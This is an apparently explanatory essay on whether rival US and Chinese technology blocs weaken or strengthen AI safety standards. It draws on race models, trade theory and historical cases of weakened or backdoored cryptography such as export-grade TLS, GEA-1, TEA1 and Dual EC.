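# Does fragmentation into rival technology blocs make AI safety standards weaker or stronger?

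## What the question asks, and the two opposing predictions

AI safety standards are requirements and agreed methods for building and testing AI systems so that they do less harm. Some are legal duties, such as reporting serious incidents to a government office. Others are voluntary, such as a company's promise of pre-deployment testing, in which examiners check a new model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before its public release. Governments began to write such standards in earnest in the early 2020s, while the United States and China were competing to build the most capable systems. Companies in those two countries now make nearly all frontier models, which are those among the most capable at a given time.

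Competition has begun to sort governments into technology blocs, groups of states that share suppliers, rules or institutions for a technology and limit their dependence on a rival group. Predictions differ on whether these blocs weaken or strengthen safety standards. Some people expect a race to the bottom, in which competitors loosen their standards one after another because each fears losing ground. Others expect a race to the top, in which buyers, markets or reputation reward stricter standards and laxer competitors tighten theirs to keep up. Both predictions have serious theory behind them, and they concern somewhat different things. The difference is easier to see after identifying the blocs and defining "weaker".

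### The blocs as they stand

The American grouping is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI: critical minerals, energy, semiconductors, advanced manufacturing and computing infrastructure. The seven founding signatories were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, lists 25 signatories by August 2026, and 35 countries that had signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement.

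Pax Silica is mostly about supply and has little to do with how anyone tests a model. Where the American grouping does touch regulation, it leans towards less of it. Signatories of the second document, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in full as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, aim to champion a "pro-growth regulatory environment". They want AI to be "secure and trusted", but the word "safety" does not appear in the text. The statement is thin evidence of loosening, since it obliges nobody to repeal or weaken a rule, but it does show that the members were willing to favour lighter regulation in public.

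In November 2026 ten governments went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. American officials proposed five working groups to go with it. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) noted in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) that the declaration contains no common list of controlled technologies and no binding export controls against China. China's foreign ministry replied that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should form closed, exclusive circles around it.

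China has been forming its own bloc. In July 2026, 29 governments founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai, and Chinese leaders offer partner countries open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The European Union belongs to the American bloc, but it also looks like a third bloc because it has its own AI law, the AI Act. The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration on the EU's behalf on 25 June 2026 and presents this as a contribution to Europe's "tech sovereignty" (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). According to 观察者网, some member states worry that the American rules are too broad and could reduce Europe's freedom to regulate.

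Kazakhstan has gone furthest in refusing to choose between the blocs. It signed both the Pax Silica declaration and the AI Opportunity Statement in Washington on 25 June 2026 (Government of Kazakhstan, *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure*, 2026), and three weeks later it became a founding member of the Chinese organization. *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (Haidar, 2026) points to practical motives, namely American chips and investment, and trade with neighbouring China, one of the country's leading trading partners. Its technology also comes from both countries. According to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, both national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and the first started late because it had to wait for an American export licence, while China provides parts of several other layers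 of the technology stack.

American officials would like to stop partners from hedging between blocs. The State Department drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside" membership of initiatives with conflicting expectations. Martina (2026) reported the draft for Reuters in August, in *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, but could not establish when or in what form it would be sent. Other partners hedge more quietly. An Emirati official told Axios that his country sought "strategic autonomy" by working with trusted partners (*China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, 2026).

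The blocs are real, but they are loose and overlap. If a country has joined one, you can infer something about where it hopes to buy chips, but not much about which safety rules its companies follow.

### Fragmentation, rivalry and three kinds of "weaker"

Fragmentation and rivalry tend to be discussed together, and most of the confusion in this debate comes from not separating them. Fragmentation is the division of a technology's rules, standards or supply between blocs. Rivalry is the motive to get ahead of another bloc. Each can exist without the other. Countries use different electrical plugs without competing over them, and two American AI companies can race each other under the same laws.

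The distinction between fragmentation and rivalry matters because the remedies differ. If fragmentation weakens safety standards, governments should harmonize their rules, even if they are on bad terms. If rivalry weakens them, a common rulebook may achieve little because each side will look for ways around it, and friendly regulators may be able to keep quite different rules safely.

"Weaker" can also mean three things. The written rule can become less stringent. Testing can get worse if examiners have less time with a product, less access to its inner workings, worse methods, or less freedom to report what they find. And the product itself can become more dangerous for the people who use it or live near it.

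The stringency of rules, the quality of testing and actual safety often do not move together. A parliament can pass a demanding law but give the agency that enforces it only six employees, which raises stringency without improving testing. A government can repeal a legal duty to test while its own laboratory gets better at testing systems that developers submit voluntarily. A strict rule can lower safety if it drives users from a supervised product to an unsupervised one. Anyone can measure stringency by reading the law. Safety is the outcome people care about, but it is by far the hardest of the three to observe, especially for accidents so rare that none has happened yet. People are therefore tempted to treat evidence about the rules as evidence about harm.

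### Why rivals might cut safety: a model of the race

The best-known formal argument for the prediction that standards weaken comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. It models a race between teams to build the first truly powerful AI, which all of them expect to transform the world. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the model also fits other technology races. A team in the model can easily stand for a bloc, though a bloc contains many companies and rarely acts as one player.

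Each team has a capability level c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score in the race is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If it works, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If it causes a disaster, every team gets 0. A team values a rival's success as much as its own when e = 0, and considers it as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

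Suppose two teams each know exactly how capable the other is. The leader is ahead by Δ and sets its safety level at s. What should the trailing team do?

It can hang back. The leader's AI then works with probability s, which leaves the second team with 1 − e, so hanging back is worth s(1 − e). Or it can undercut. To overtake a leader who is Δ ahead, the second team has to drop its own safety to just below s − Δ. It then wins, and its AI works with about that probability, so undercutting is worth roughly s − Δ. Undercutting therefore pays only if

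s − Δ > s(1 − e)

Subtract s from both sides and this becomes s > Δ/e. As long as the leader keeps its safety at or below Δ/e, the second team does better by leaving it alone. The leader has no reason to go lower than it must, and safety cannot exceed 1, so the leader settles at

s = min(1, Δ/e)

which is the result that Armstrong and colleagues give for this case.

Suppose the lead is Δ = 0.2. With total enmity, e = 1, the leader can sustain a safety level of only 0.2, and disaster follows four times in five. With e = 0.25, it can sustain 0.8, and disaster follows one time in five. The leader could not do better in the milder case. If it tried s = 0.9, the second team would get 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 by staying behind and about 0.7 by undercutting, so it would undercut. At s = 0.8, both options are worth 0.6, so the second team gains nothing by undercutting.

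The two cases have the same technology and the same gap between the teams, so their results differ only because of how much the teams mind losing to each other. That is rivalry in the sense defined above. The model contains no rules that could differ, so nothing in it corresponds to fragmentation. With full information and teams that don't mind losing to each other (e = 0), the winning team keeps complete safety however many competitors there are.

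Armstrong and colleagues then average over the possible gaps between teams whose capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and some maximum µ. When µ is high, winning depends mostly on skill, and cutting corners adds little. For µ = 2 and two teams at full enmity who know each other's capabilities exactly, their formula gives a disaster probability of about 42%. Halving the enmity lowers it to 23%. With five teams at full enmity, it rises to 67%.

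The paper's surprising result is that disaster becomes less likely when teams know less about capability. With the same two teams at full enmity, its probability falls from 42% to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and to zero if neither knows even that. A team that cannot tell whether it is ahead or behind has only a modest chance of deciding the race with any particular cut in safety, and it bears the added risk every time it wins. Taken at face value, this is a reason for rival blocs not to share information about their capabilities. The model does not cover sharing safeguard test results or methods for finding faults, and it gives no reason to think that sharing these would do harm.

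The leader's safety is the ratio Δ/e, so it rises with a longer lead (Δ) and falls with greater enmity (e). American export controls on chips are partly an attempt to lengthen the lead, but they may well raise enmity too. If a policy raises Δ from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raises e from 0.25 to 0.5, the leader's safety falls from 0.8 to 0.6, even though the policy lengthened the lead as intended.

The model shows that certain incentives are enough to undermine safety, but it contains no data on whether real developers face them. Its result depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that safety always slows development. Some precautions do slow it, such as holding back a finished AI system for two months of testing, but others make a product more reliable and therefore easier to sell, and for those the model's central trade-off disappears. The second is that the race happens only once and a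 single winner takes everything. Unlike a contestant in a one-off race, a company that sells AI systems year after year can fall behind for a quarter and recover, and it has a reputation to protect.

Other simplifications could bias the model's predictions in either direction. The model has no customers, courts or regulators, all of which might keep safety higher. But a disaster in the model hurts the winner as much as anyone, which discourages it from cutting safety. A developer that could pass most of the harm on to others would have reason to cut safety further than the formula predicts.

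### The regulation sacrifice

The race model is about developers. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, makes the corresponding argument about governments in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Abiri uses the term "regulation sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, because each month of extra speed adds more to national security than oversight could.

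He finds this belief in many places. In early 2025 Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. OpenAI and Google both framed their advice to the American government around global competition, and OpenAI named the Chinese Communist Party as the competitor. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters of the ban warned that the country would otherwise lose the race to China.

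Abiri does not dispute that there is a contest or that security matters in it, but he argues that deregulation fails to achieve its own goal. For it to make sense, he says, three premises have to hold: the lead a country gains by deregulating must last, the rules it drops must really have been slowing it down, and the country must end up more secure.

He argues against a lasting lead by citing Stanford University's AI Index, in which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. To dispute the idea that rules are a heavy burden, he draws largely on research into environmental regulation, including a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato that found generally small effects on competitiveness. He also expects deregulation to harm security, in the near term by helping hackers and propagandists, somewhat later by spreading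 the knowledge needed for biological weapons, and in the long run by hurrying countries into deploying systems they cannot control.

The step about drag is probably the weakest. Environmental rules apply mostly to mature industries where a year's delay is tolerable, and the finding may not carry over to a field in which a model can be out of date within months. The point about diffusion is stronger, but in Armstrong and colleagues' formula the leader cuts safety most when the gap is narrow. If leads last only months, cutting safety to extend one is futile, yet the temptation to do it is greatest. Abiri's title describes this trap, in which each side deregulates for an advantage that the other soon cancels, and both end up with the added risk.

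Abiri's description matters more than his rebuttal for the question of how blocs affect standards. Legislators can loosen the rules because they believe in a trade-off between safety and speed, or find the belief useful, even if it is false. Still, his evidence on this point consists mostly of what people have said, not changes to the rules. Congress did not enact the ten-year ban, and companies have long cited foreign competition to oppose regulation, sometimes without success.

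### Why rivals might raise standards

The case for stronger standards starts from trade. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel sought to explain why decades of growing trade had not lowered consumer and environmental rules to the level of the laxest country. His central example was car exhausts. American federal law allowed California to set tighter limits than the rest of the country, and carmakers met them because the California market was too large to abandon. Congress later raised the national standard towards California's. In Europe, German manufacturers that already made cleaner cars for American buyers supported stricter European limits, over the objections of competitors that sold mainly at home.

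The German example shows how the mechanism works. A rich jurisdiction sets a strict rule for products sold there, and foreign exporters pay to comply. Those exporters then benefit if their own country adopts the same rule, because it burdens competitors who have not yet made the investment. This shifts the political balance in the second country, and its rules tighten. No treaty is needed, and the companies need not care much about clean air.

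Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, turned the observation into a theory of European influence, first in a 2012 article and then in a book, *The Brussels Effect* (2020). The Brussels effect is the spread of European Union rules abroad that occurs because firms prefer to make one product that meets the strictest large market's rules. Bradford gives five conditions for it. The market must be too big for firms to give up. Its regulators must have the expertise and power to enforce their rules. They must also want strict rules. The rules must apply to something firms cannot move elsewhere, such as consumers, who stay in Europe even if a company moves its headquarters. It must also be impractical or expensive for firms to make one version for Europe and another for everyone else.

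The last condition depends on a comparison of costs. A hypothetical firm sells 3 million units a year in a strict market and 1 million in a lax one. Meeting the strict rule adds $2 to the cost of each unit. Designing and maintaining a second, laxer version costs $5 million a year, however many units the firm sells. If the firm builds the strict product for everyone, it pays $2 on 4 million units, or $8 million. If it builds two versions, it pays $2 on 3 million units plus the $5 million, or $11 million. The firm therefore sells the strict product in both markets because that is cheaper.

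| Situation | Strict product everywhere | Strict in one market, lax in the other | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million units in the strict market, 1 million in the lax one | $8m | $11m | Strict everywhere |
| The lax market grows to 4 million units | $14m | $11m | Two levels of safety |
| The lax market is back at 1 million units but insists on a local version anyway | $13m | $11m | Two levels of safety |

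In general, the firm builds a single strict product when the fixed cost of a second version exceeds the added cost per unit multiplied by sales in the lax market. The other two rows in the table describe things that blocs do. A bloc with lax rules can grow until it is worth making a separate version for it. It can also demand a separate version for reasons unrelated to safety, such as local data storage, domestic chips or political censorship. The firm then has to pay for the second version anyway, so whether it makes that version safe depends only on the added $2 a unit. If the strict bloc shuts the firm out altogether, the firm can't sell the strict product there and has no commercial reason to make it.

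How well AI fits Bradford's conditions depends on the rule. A developer can easily switch off a feature for European users, so a rule about what users see may change only the European version. Rules on how a company trains a model, or tests it before release, are harder to confine to one market, because a developer that sells the same model everywhere trains it only once. Vogel's account suggests a limit, because trading up worked best for the properties of traded products, which the importing country can inspect, and less well for conditions inside the factory. Much of what matters for AI safety is similarly internal to the laboratory, including how it guards its models and what it does with the ones it never sells.

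Standards can also get stronger without trade, because regulators can learn from each other. When one agency finds a fault, its foreign counterpart gains a test it didn't have to develop and a reason to ask why it missed the fault. Suppose two agencies each miss one dangerous fault in five, independently of each other. Both will then miss the same fault only one time in twenty-five. This is an argument for fragmentation, since agencies that use the same test will miss the same faults. Rivalry gives each side a reason to look hard for defects in the other's products, but also to exaggerate them, keep its own best methods secret and dismiss the other side's findings. The second test helps only if someone who can change the product believes the result.

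These arguments conflict with the race model less than they seem to. Vogel and Bradford explain what happens to written rules and the design of ordinary products in open markets, and Armstrong and colleagues explain how careful a developer will be when it thinks everything depends on finishing first. Rules on chatbots could therefore tighten around the world while the laboratories building their successors take more risks.

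### Standing apart, and slipping through the gaps

Standards might also fail to converge in either direction. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in *All Politics Is Global* (2007) that the outcome depends on whether the governments with the largest home markets agree. Changing a country's rules burdens its companies and voters. A small country will often accept that burden to get into a big market, but a government that already has a big market at home gains much less and can refuse. When the great powers want similar things, they coordinate, and most other countries follow. When they do not, and smaller countries have no strong preference of their own, the result is what Drezner calls rival standards, in which each power keeps its own rules and recruits allies to them. His example was genetically modified food, on which the United States and the European Union each held to their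 position for years and sought support for it abroad.

The draft State Department letter fits this account, and so does Kazakhstan's reluctance to comply with it. But Pax Silica recruits countries for supply chains, and countries that buy from the same suppliers can regulate very differently. These examples therefore don't show whether the blocs will recruit as hard for their safety rules.

Regulatory arbitrage means shifting an activity to the jurisdiction with the weakest rules, and many predictions of a race to the bottom rest on this threat. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) treats arbitrage and fragmentation as risks that governments and companies have to trade off against each other. If a country keeps its rules strict and its market open, developers may leave and sell to it from abroad. The country can prevent this by requiring everyone who sells there to follow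 its rules, but then it loses suppliers who will not comply, and the market splits.

Countries with similar interests could form a club and agree on common rules, which would remove developers' reason to move from one member to another. Lancieri and his co-authors expect pressure for such clubs, but they also expect them to struggle because the stakes are high and the members' interests differ. They see a pull towards isolation as a result. Abiri takes their overall forecast to be a largely fragmented world with occasional harmonization. A club's rules also don't bind developers outside it. If the most dangerous model comes from a non-member and anyone can download it, the members' strict rules protect them from little except the models developed in other member countries.

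### Four questions for the cases

The theories disagree mainly because they assume different circumstances, so it is useful to find out which of those circumstances hold in a real case. Four questions cover most of these circumstances, and we ask them about each case that follows, from cryptography to the channel between Washington and Beijing for AI incidents.

- Who bears the harm? A government whose own citizens suffer from a bad product has a reason to keep standards up whatever its rivals do. If the harm falls abroad, or on everyone alike, that reason shrinks, because the country that takes the precaution pays all of the cost and gets a fraction of the benefit.

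- Can outsiders inspect the product? Buyers cannot reward safety that they cannot see, and regulators cannot learn from a rival's product if they never get to examine it. Inspection also settles whether a promise between rivals is worth anything. It is a matter of degree: a foreign tester may be able to question a model through its public interface and still have no access to the version without safeguards, or to the records of its training.

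- Is market access at stake? Trading up and the Brussels effect both depend on a company that wants to sell to the stricter side and still may. Where a bloc has already excluded the other side's suppliers, its rules have lost their hold on them.

- Does safety cost speed? The race model assumes that it always does, and Abiri argues that it often does not. The answer can differ between two precautions for the same product, and it depends on how long a delay the competitors can bear. It also has to cover what decision-makers believed at the time, since a minister who thinks that testing will lose the race may cut it whether or not that is true.

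## Cryptography: export controls and rival national ciphers

A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a secret number, and its length in bits determines how many values an eavesdropper would have to try. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles that number. A design flaw can make a cipher much weaker than its key length suggests, just as a ten-dial lock offers little security if eight of the dials do nothing.

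Governments want their own citizens and companies to have strong encryption, but they also want to read what foreigners write, and these aims are incompatible. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams cut safety because precautions slow them down. A government that weakens a foreigner's cipher does so to read the messages, not to save time. The race model leaves out this way for rivalry to lower safety.

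### Export-grade encryption

In the early 1990s, American law classified strong encryption as a munition. A software company could fairly easily get permission to export a product if it encrypted messages with 40-bit keys and used keys of at most 512 bits for the step in which two computers agree on a shared secret. Keys for that step have to be longer because an attacker can solve a mathematical problem, such as factoring a large number, instead of trying every possible key.

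Netscape developed SSL, the protocol that protects web traffic, in 1995 and included weak "export-grade" encryption options in it. TLS, which replaced SSL in 1999, kept the weak options. Netscape's browser had 128-bit keys in its American version and 40-bit keys in its international version, but the American version was hard enough to get that many Americans used the weaker one too. Even then, 40-bit keys gave little protection. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit Netscape message in eight days with about 120 workstations.

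American companies fought the rules because foreign customers could buy stronger products elsewhere. The government relaxed them on 14 January 2000, after a long period that Diffie and Landau (2000) describe in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* as a tug of war with the computer industry. Commercial competition therefore strengthened encryption, roughly as Vogel's account of trade would predict, after strategic rivalry had weakened it.

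The weak code outlived the rule. Browser makers stopped offering export-grade options, but the software libraries underneath still contained the code to handle them, and many servers went on accepting them. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack, FREAK, that exploited these leftovers. Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017), in *A Messy State of the Union*, explain how it worked:

1. A browser asks a website for a strong key. An attacker sitting between them changes the request into one for an export-grade key.
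2. The server replies with a 512-bit key and signs it.
3. The browser ought to reject a key it never asked for. Because of a programming error, many browsers accepted it.
4. The attacker factors the key and can then impersonate the website.

Factoring an export-grade key took a few hours on rented cloud computers, and many servers reused the same key for days, which gave an attacker plenty of time. Most browsers on both mobile phones and desktop computers were faulty. More than a quarter of the servers offering encrypted web pages still accepted export-grade keys, including the one hosting the NSA's public website. Publicity quickly reduced the share of vulnerable servers, which fell from about 26% to under 10% in a week, according to Help Net Security's *Search for vulnerable servers unearths weak, thousands-times repeated RSA keys*.

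Two months later a second team published Logjam, which Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) describe in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*. Logjam exploited a flaw in TLS itself, whereas FREAK depended on a programming error. A server signed the numbers it proposed for agreeing on a key, but the signature did not cover whether those numbers were export-grade, so an attacker could pass weak ones off as strong. The attacker then had to break the key while the connection was still opening. Most of the calculation could be done in advance because it depended only on a large prime number, and 92% of the vulnerable popular sites used one of two primes. After a week of preparation for each prime, Adrian and colleagues could break a connection in about 70 seconds. They found about 45,000 vulnerable sites among the million most popular domains, or 8.4% of those that offered encryption.

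A third attack, DROWN, followed in 2016. Heninger's slides, *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*, report that a quarter of popular sites were vulnerable to it. All these figures measure exposure, not theft. Still, the people exposed were no longer the foreigners whom the rules had targeted. Adrian and colleagues point out that the original key sizes were supposed to be breakable only by the NSA, but that after two decades of better algorithms and faster computers, many others could break them too. Because software spreads and stays in use, exporters struggle to confine a weakened version to its intended users. Export controls on AI models may face the same difficulty.

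### Hidden weaknesses in phones and radios

Anyone who read the TLS specification could see that its export options were weak. The weakness of two European ciphers from the same period was kept secret, and users had to trust that the ciphers were strong.

GEA-1 protected mobile data on GPRS, the service that brought the internet to many phones around 2000. It has a 64-bit key, but *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Beierle, Derbez and colleagues, 2021) showed that the cipher's real strength is about 40 bits. When the cipher loads the key into its three registers, two of them can take only about a trillion combined starting positions. An attacker who knows only 65 bits of the stream that scrambles the message can search these positions with a well-equipped computer.

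The team also tested whether the flaw could be an accident by generating similar ciphers at random. In a million tries, none came close to being as weak, according to Vice's *Bombshell report finds phone network encryption was deliberately weakened*. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body that had designed GEA-1, admitted the weakness to reporters and said it had followed export regulations. Most websites did not yet use TLS when GPRS was new, so the damage was broad, and a European reading email on a phone had the same weak protection as anyone abroad. Phones still supported GEA-1 two decades later. The researchers warned manufacturers before publishing so that the manufacturers could remove it, according to *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* by CASA, the Bochum research cluster where part of the team works.

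TEA1 is one of several ciphers in TETRA, a European radio standard used by police forces, emergency services, armies and industrial companies. Engineers at Philips in Eindhoven developed TEA1 in 1996 and 1997. It reduces an 80-bit key to 32 bits, leaving about 4.3 billion possible keys. One of the developers told Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cipher equipment, that the reduction was mandatory for export approval. *All Cops Are Broadcasting* (2023), a set of slides from the Dutch security company Midnight Blue, labels TEA2 as the cipher for European public safety, TEA3 as the one for public safety elsewhere and TEA1 as "readily exportable".

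| Cipher | What it protects | Key length as described | Real strength | Weakness published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-grade SSL and TLS | Web traffic | 40 bits for messages | 40 bits | Openly weak from 1995 |
| GEA-1 | Mobile data | 64 bits | About 40 bits | 2021 |
| TEA1 | Professional radio | 80 bits | 32 bits | 2023 |

*Encryption made for police and military radios may be easily cracked* reports that TEA1 was the only option for police and armies in countries that Europe did not consider friendly, such as Iran, but that American pipelines, railways and power grids also used it. For such infrastructure, false transmissions may be a greater danger than eavesdropping. TETRA does not authenticate individual transmissions, as Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) explains, so someone who gets onto the network can send false ones.

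Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) reverse-engineered TETRA's secret ciphers and gave the first thorough public analysis of the standard in *All cops are broadcasting*. They could break a TEA1 key in a minute on an ordinary laptop. ETSI replied that TEA1's 32-bit key strength had been appropriate in the late 1990s. Crypto Museum reports that the researchers responded by breaking it on a laptop from 1998. ETSI later published the algorithms. In 2025 the same researchers found that one product that adds extra encryption to TETRA cut a 128-bit key to 56 bits.

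Some governments had known for years that TEA1 was weak. A leaked 2006 American diplomatic cable about an Italian sale of TETRA radios to Iran described the radios' encryption as under 40 bits. Midnight Blue thinks the most capable hostile states probably already had the secret specifications, through theft or through manufacturers on their territory. This is a problem for the theory that rival blocs check each other's products. A regulator may publish a fault it finds in a foreign product, but an intelligence agency gains more by secretly exploiting it. In both cases, the public warning came from academics and a small company.

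### Dual EC and the reputation of NIST

The American government also weakened a cryptographic standard meant to protect everyone. Ciphers need random numbers for their keys, and a computer makes these by stretching a small amount of true randomness into a long sequence. If someone else can predict the sequence, the length of the keys no longer matters. Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), a method for producing such sequences, came from the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) put it in a standard in 2006.

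The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object whose points can be added together. Suppose the generator's internal state is a number s. It publishes most of the x-coordinate of sQ as its output, and takes the x-coordinate of sP as its next state. Working back from sQ to s is infeasible. But suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can multiply the output point by d:

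d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

This reveals the generator's next state and therefore all its later output. The generator omits 16 bits of each output, so the eavesdropper has to try about 65,000 candidates, which a computer can do easily.

Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, trace how the random number generator of that name got into standards around the world. In 2003 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had a nearly finished standard for generating random numbers, without Dual EC. Nineteen of the 24 countries that voted approved the draft. The United States objected to the whole document and attached 153 pages of its own text, which included Dual EC. In 2005 ISO adopted a standard that included Dual EC.

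In 2004 John Kelsey, a cryptographer at NIST, asked where Q came from, and a colleague on the drafting committee answered that the NSA had blocked the idea of generating it more openly. In 2006 researchers in Norway and the Netherlands showed that the output was measurably biased. In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly described the possible back door. Despite these warnings, NIST kept the method because it had no evidence that anyone had the secret number.

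In September 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had engineered the weakness. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of its products. FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) says the method was not widely used, because experts had long suspected it, but Bernstein and colleagues found it in dozens of commercial software libraries. Even if few products relied on it, the affair hurt NIST, because other countries followed its standards largely in the belief that it was neutral.

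Foreign participation gave almost no protection against the flaw in Dual EC. Dozens of countries belonged to ISO, but most of them relied on American expertise, and NIST in turn relied on the NSA. Kelsey's *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (2015) lists this dependence among the causes, along with a drafting committee that played down outside criticism. The argument that two agencies will seldom miss the same fault depends on each doing its own examination. Many bodies approved Dual EC on the basis of roughly one examination, done by the agency that had designed the flaw.

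The scandal improved the process. NIST withdrew its support for Dual EC in April 2014. Three months later NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), urged it to hire more cryptographers, hold open competitions where appropriate and be ready to reject the NSA's advice. NIST also promised to name NSA staff as authors of documents they helped write. Kelsey thought new procedures would mostly not be enough without a change of culture and more independent expertise.

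### Allies block Simon and Speck

ISO's members behaved differently the next time. In 2013 the NSA published Simon and Speck, two ciphers for small devices, and the United States proposed them to ISO in 2014. NSA designers served as editors of the proposed text. When national bodies first gave their views, the United States and Russia supported the ciphers, while Germany and Norway objected.

The dispute was mostly about how the NSA explained its design. Designers of a cipher normally describe the attacks they tried and why the cipher resisted them, so that others can check their reasoning. The NSA's team declined to do this for years. In 2017 it produced a document that relied largely on outside research, in which it put the ciphers' safety margin above 25% in every case. The safety margin is the share of a cipher's scrambling rounds that the best attack cannot reach. Delegates who recalculated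 the figure for Speck got at most 18%. The editors replied that the delegates had misread the document, but declined to say whether the NSA knew of attacks that outsiders had not discovered.

ISO's committee could treat a two-thirds majority as consensus, not counting abstentions. Early in 2017, 15 countries approved the draft and 8 rejected it, or 65% in favor. The vote on a revised draft later that year was 15 to 7, or 68%, but the objections continued, and a third ballot went 14 to 8. At a meeting in Wuhan in April 2018, eight of the 16 countries present voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue and four abstained.

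Dissent within the American bloc, rather than opposition from a rival one, checked the proposal. Germany and Norway, which objected, are American allies, and Russia had supported it. The objectors all remembered Dual EC and had enough cryptographers of their own to ask detailed questions.

It is unclear whether the rejection made anyone safer. The committee said it was not passing judgement on the ciphers' security. NSA officials told ISO they knew of no technique by which the agency or anyone else could exploit them, and the objectors never demonstrated a practical attack. The rejection was also incomplete. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* records that another part of ISO published standards for using both ciphers in radio tags in November 2018. The delegates may have blocked a sound design for lack of evidence, but requiring evidence is still reasonable for a product that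 everyone would depend on. NIST later filled the gap by holding a public contest for small-device ciphers. Ascon, from a largely Austrian team, won in 2023, and NIST published the standard in August 2025.

### Russia's and China's own ciphers

A government that distrusts foreign standards can write its own. Russia standardized Streebog, a hash function that computes a short fingerprint of a file, in 2012 and the cipher Kuznyechik in 2015. Both use the same S-box, a table that replaces each of 256 possible values with another. The S-box is the only part of either design that stops an attacker from describing the whole design with linear equations, so the security of both depends heavily on how it is constructed.

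The Russian designers said that they had chosen the table at random from some set and had lost the program that generated it. In *On the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik*, Léo Perrin, a cryptographer at the French institute Inria, explains that the table instead follows a compact algebraic rule. Only about 2⁸³ of the roughly 2¹⁶⁸⁴ possible tables of that size follow a rule of this kind, so the chance of drawing one by accident is about 1 in 2¹⁶⁰¹. The rule also sends certain orderly groups of inputs to orderly groups of outputs, which worried Perrin because another researcher had shown that one type of back door needs a related property.

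Perrin acknowledges that he has not found an attack. He objects that the designers hid something important and that nobody outside knows why. In February 2019 he wrote to the cryptographers who advise internet standard-setters, in *Structure in the S-box of the Russian algorithms (RFC 6986, RFC 7801)*, that the ciphers needed fresh analysis. By then ISO had accepted Streebog. At an ISO meeting that October, Perrin met the reported designer of the table, who repeated that it was random.

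China's national algorithms have met less resistance. The main ones are SM2 for digital signatures and key agreement, SM3 for file fingerprints and SM4 for encrypting data. SM4 was first published in 2006 as part of WAPI, a Chinese wireless security standard. Chinese rules require or encourage the SM algorithms in government and other sensitive systems, so foreign suppliers often have to add them to their products. ISO accepted SM2 and SM3 in 2018, the same year it rejected Simon and Speck, and it accepted SM4 in 2021.

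The designs help explain the reception. Like the Russian specifications, early specifications of SM4 gave its S-box without saying where it came from, but outsiders who reconstructed it found a familiar operation that the main American cipher also uses. SM3 closely resembles SHA-256, an American hash function, and SM2 relies on the same kind of elliptic-curve mathematics as its Western counterparts. These similarities are reassuring about back doors, but they also mean that a mathematical advance against the Western algorithms would quite possibly weaken the Chinese ones too.

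### Open contests and the post-quantum split

SM4 resembles the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in this way, and the history of AES shows that American rivalry with other countries did not always produce weak standards. In 1997, with export controls still in force, NIST invited cryptographers from any country to propose a successor to its ageing national cipher. It accepted fifteen designs from several continents. The entrants then spent two years attacking each other's work at public conferences. In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, over finalists that included designs from IBM and RSA. The NSA approved AES for top-secret American documents in 2003.

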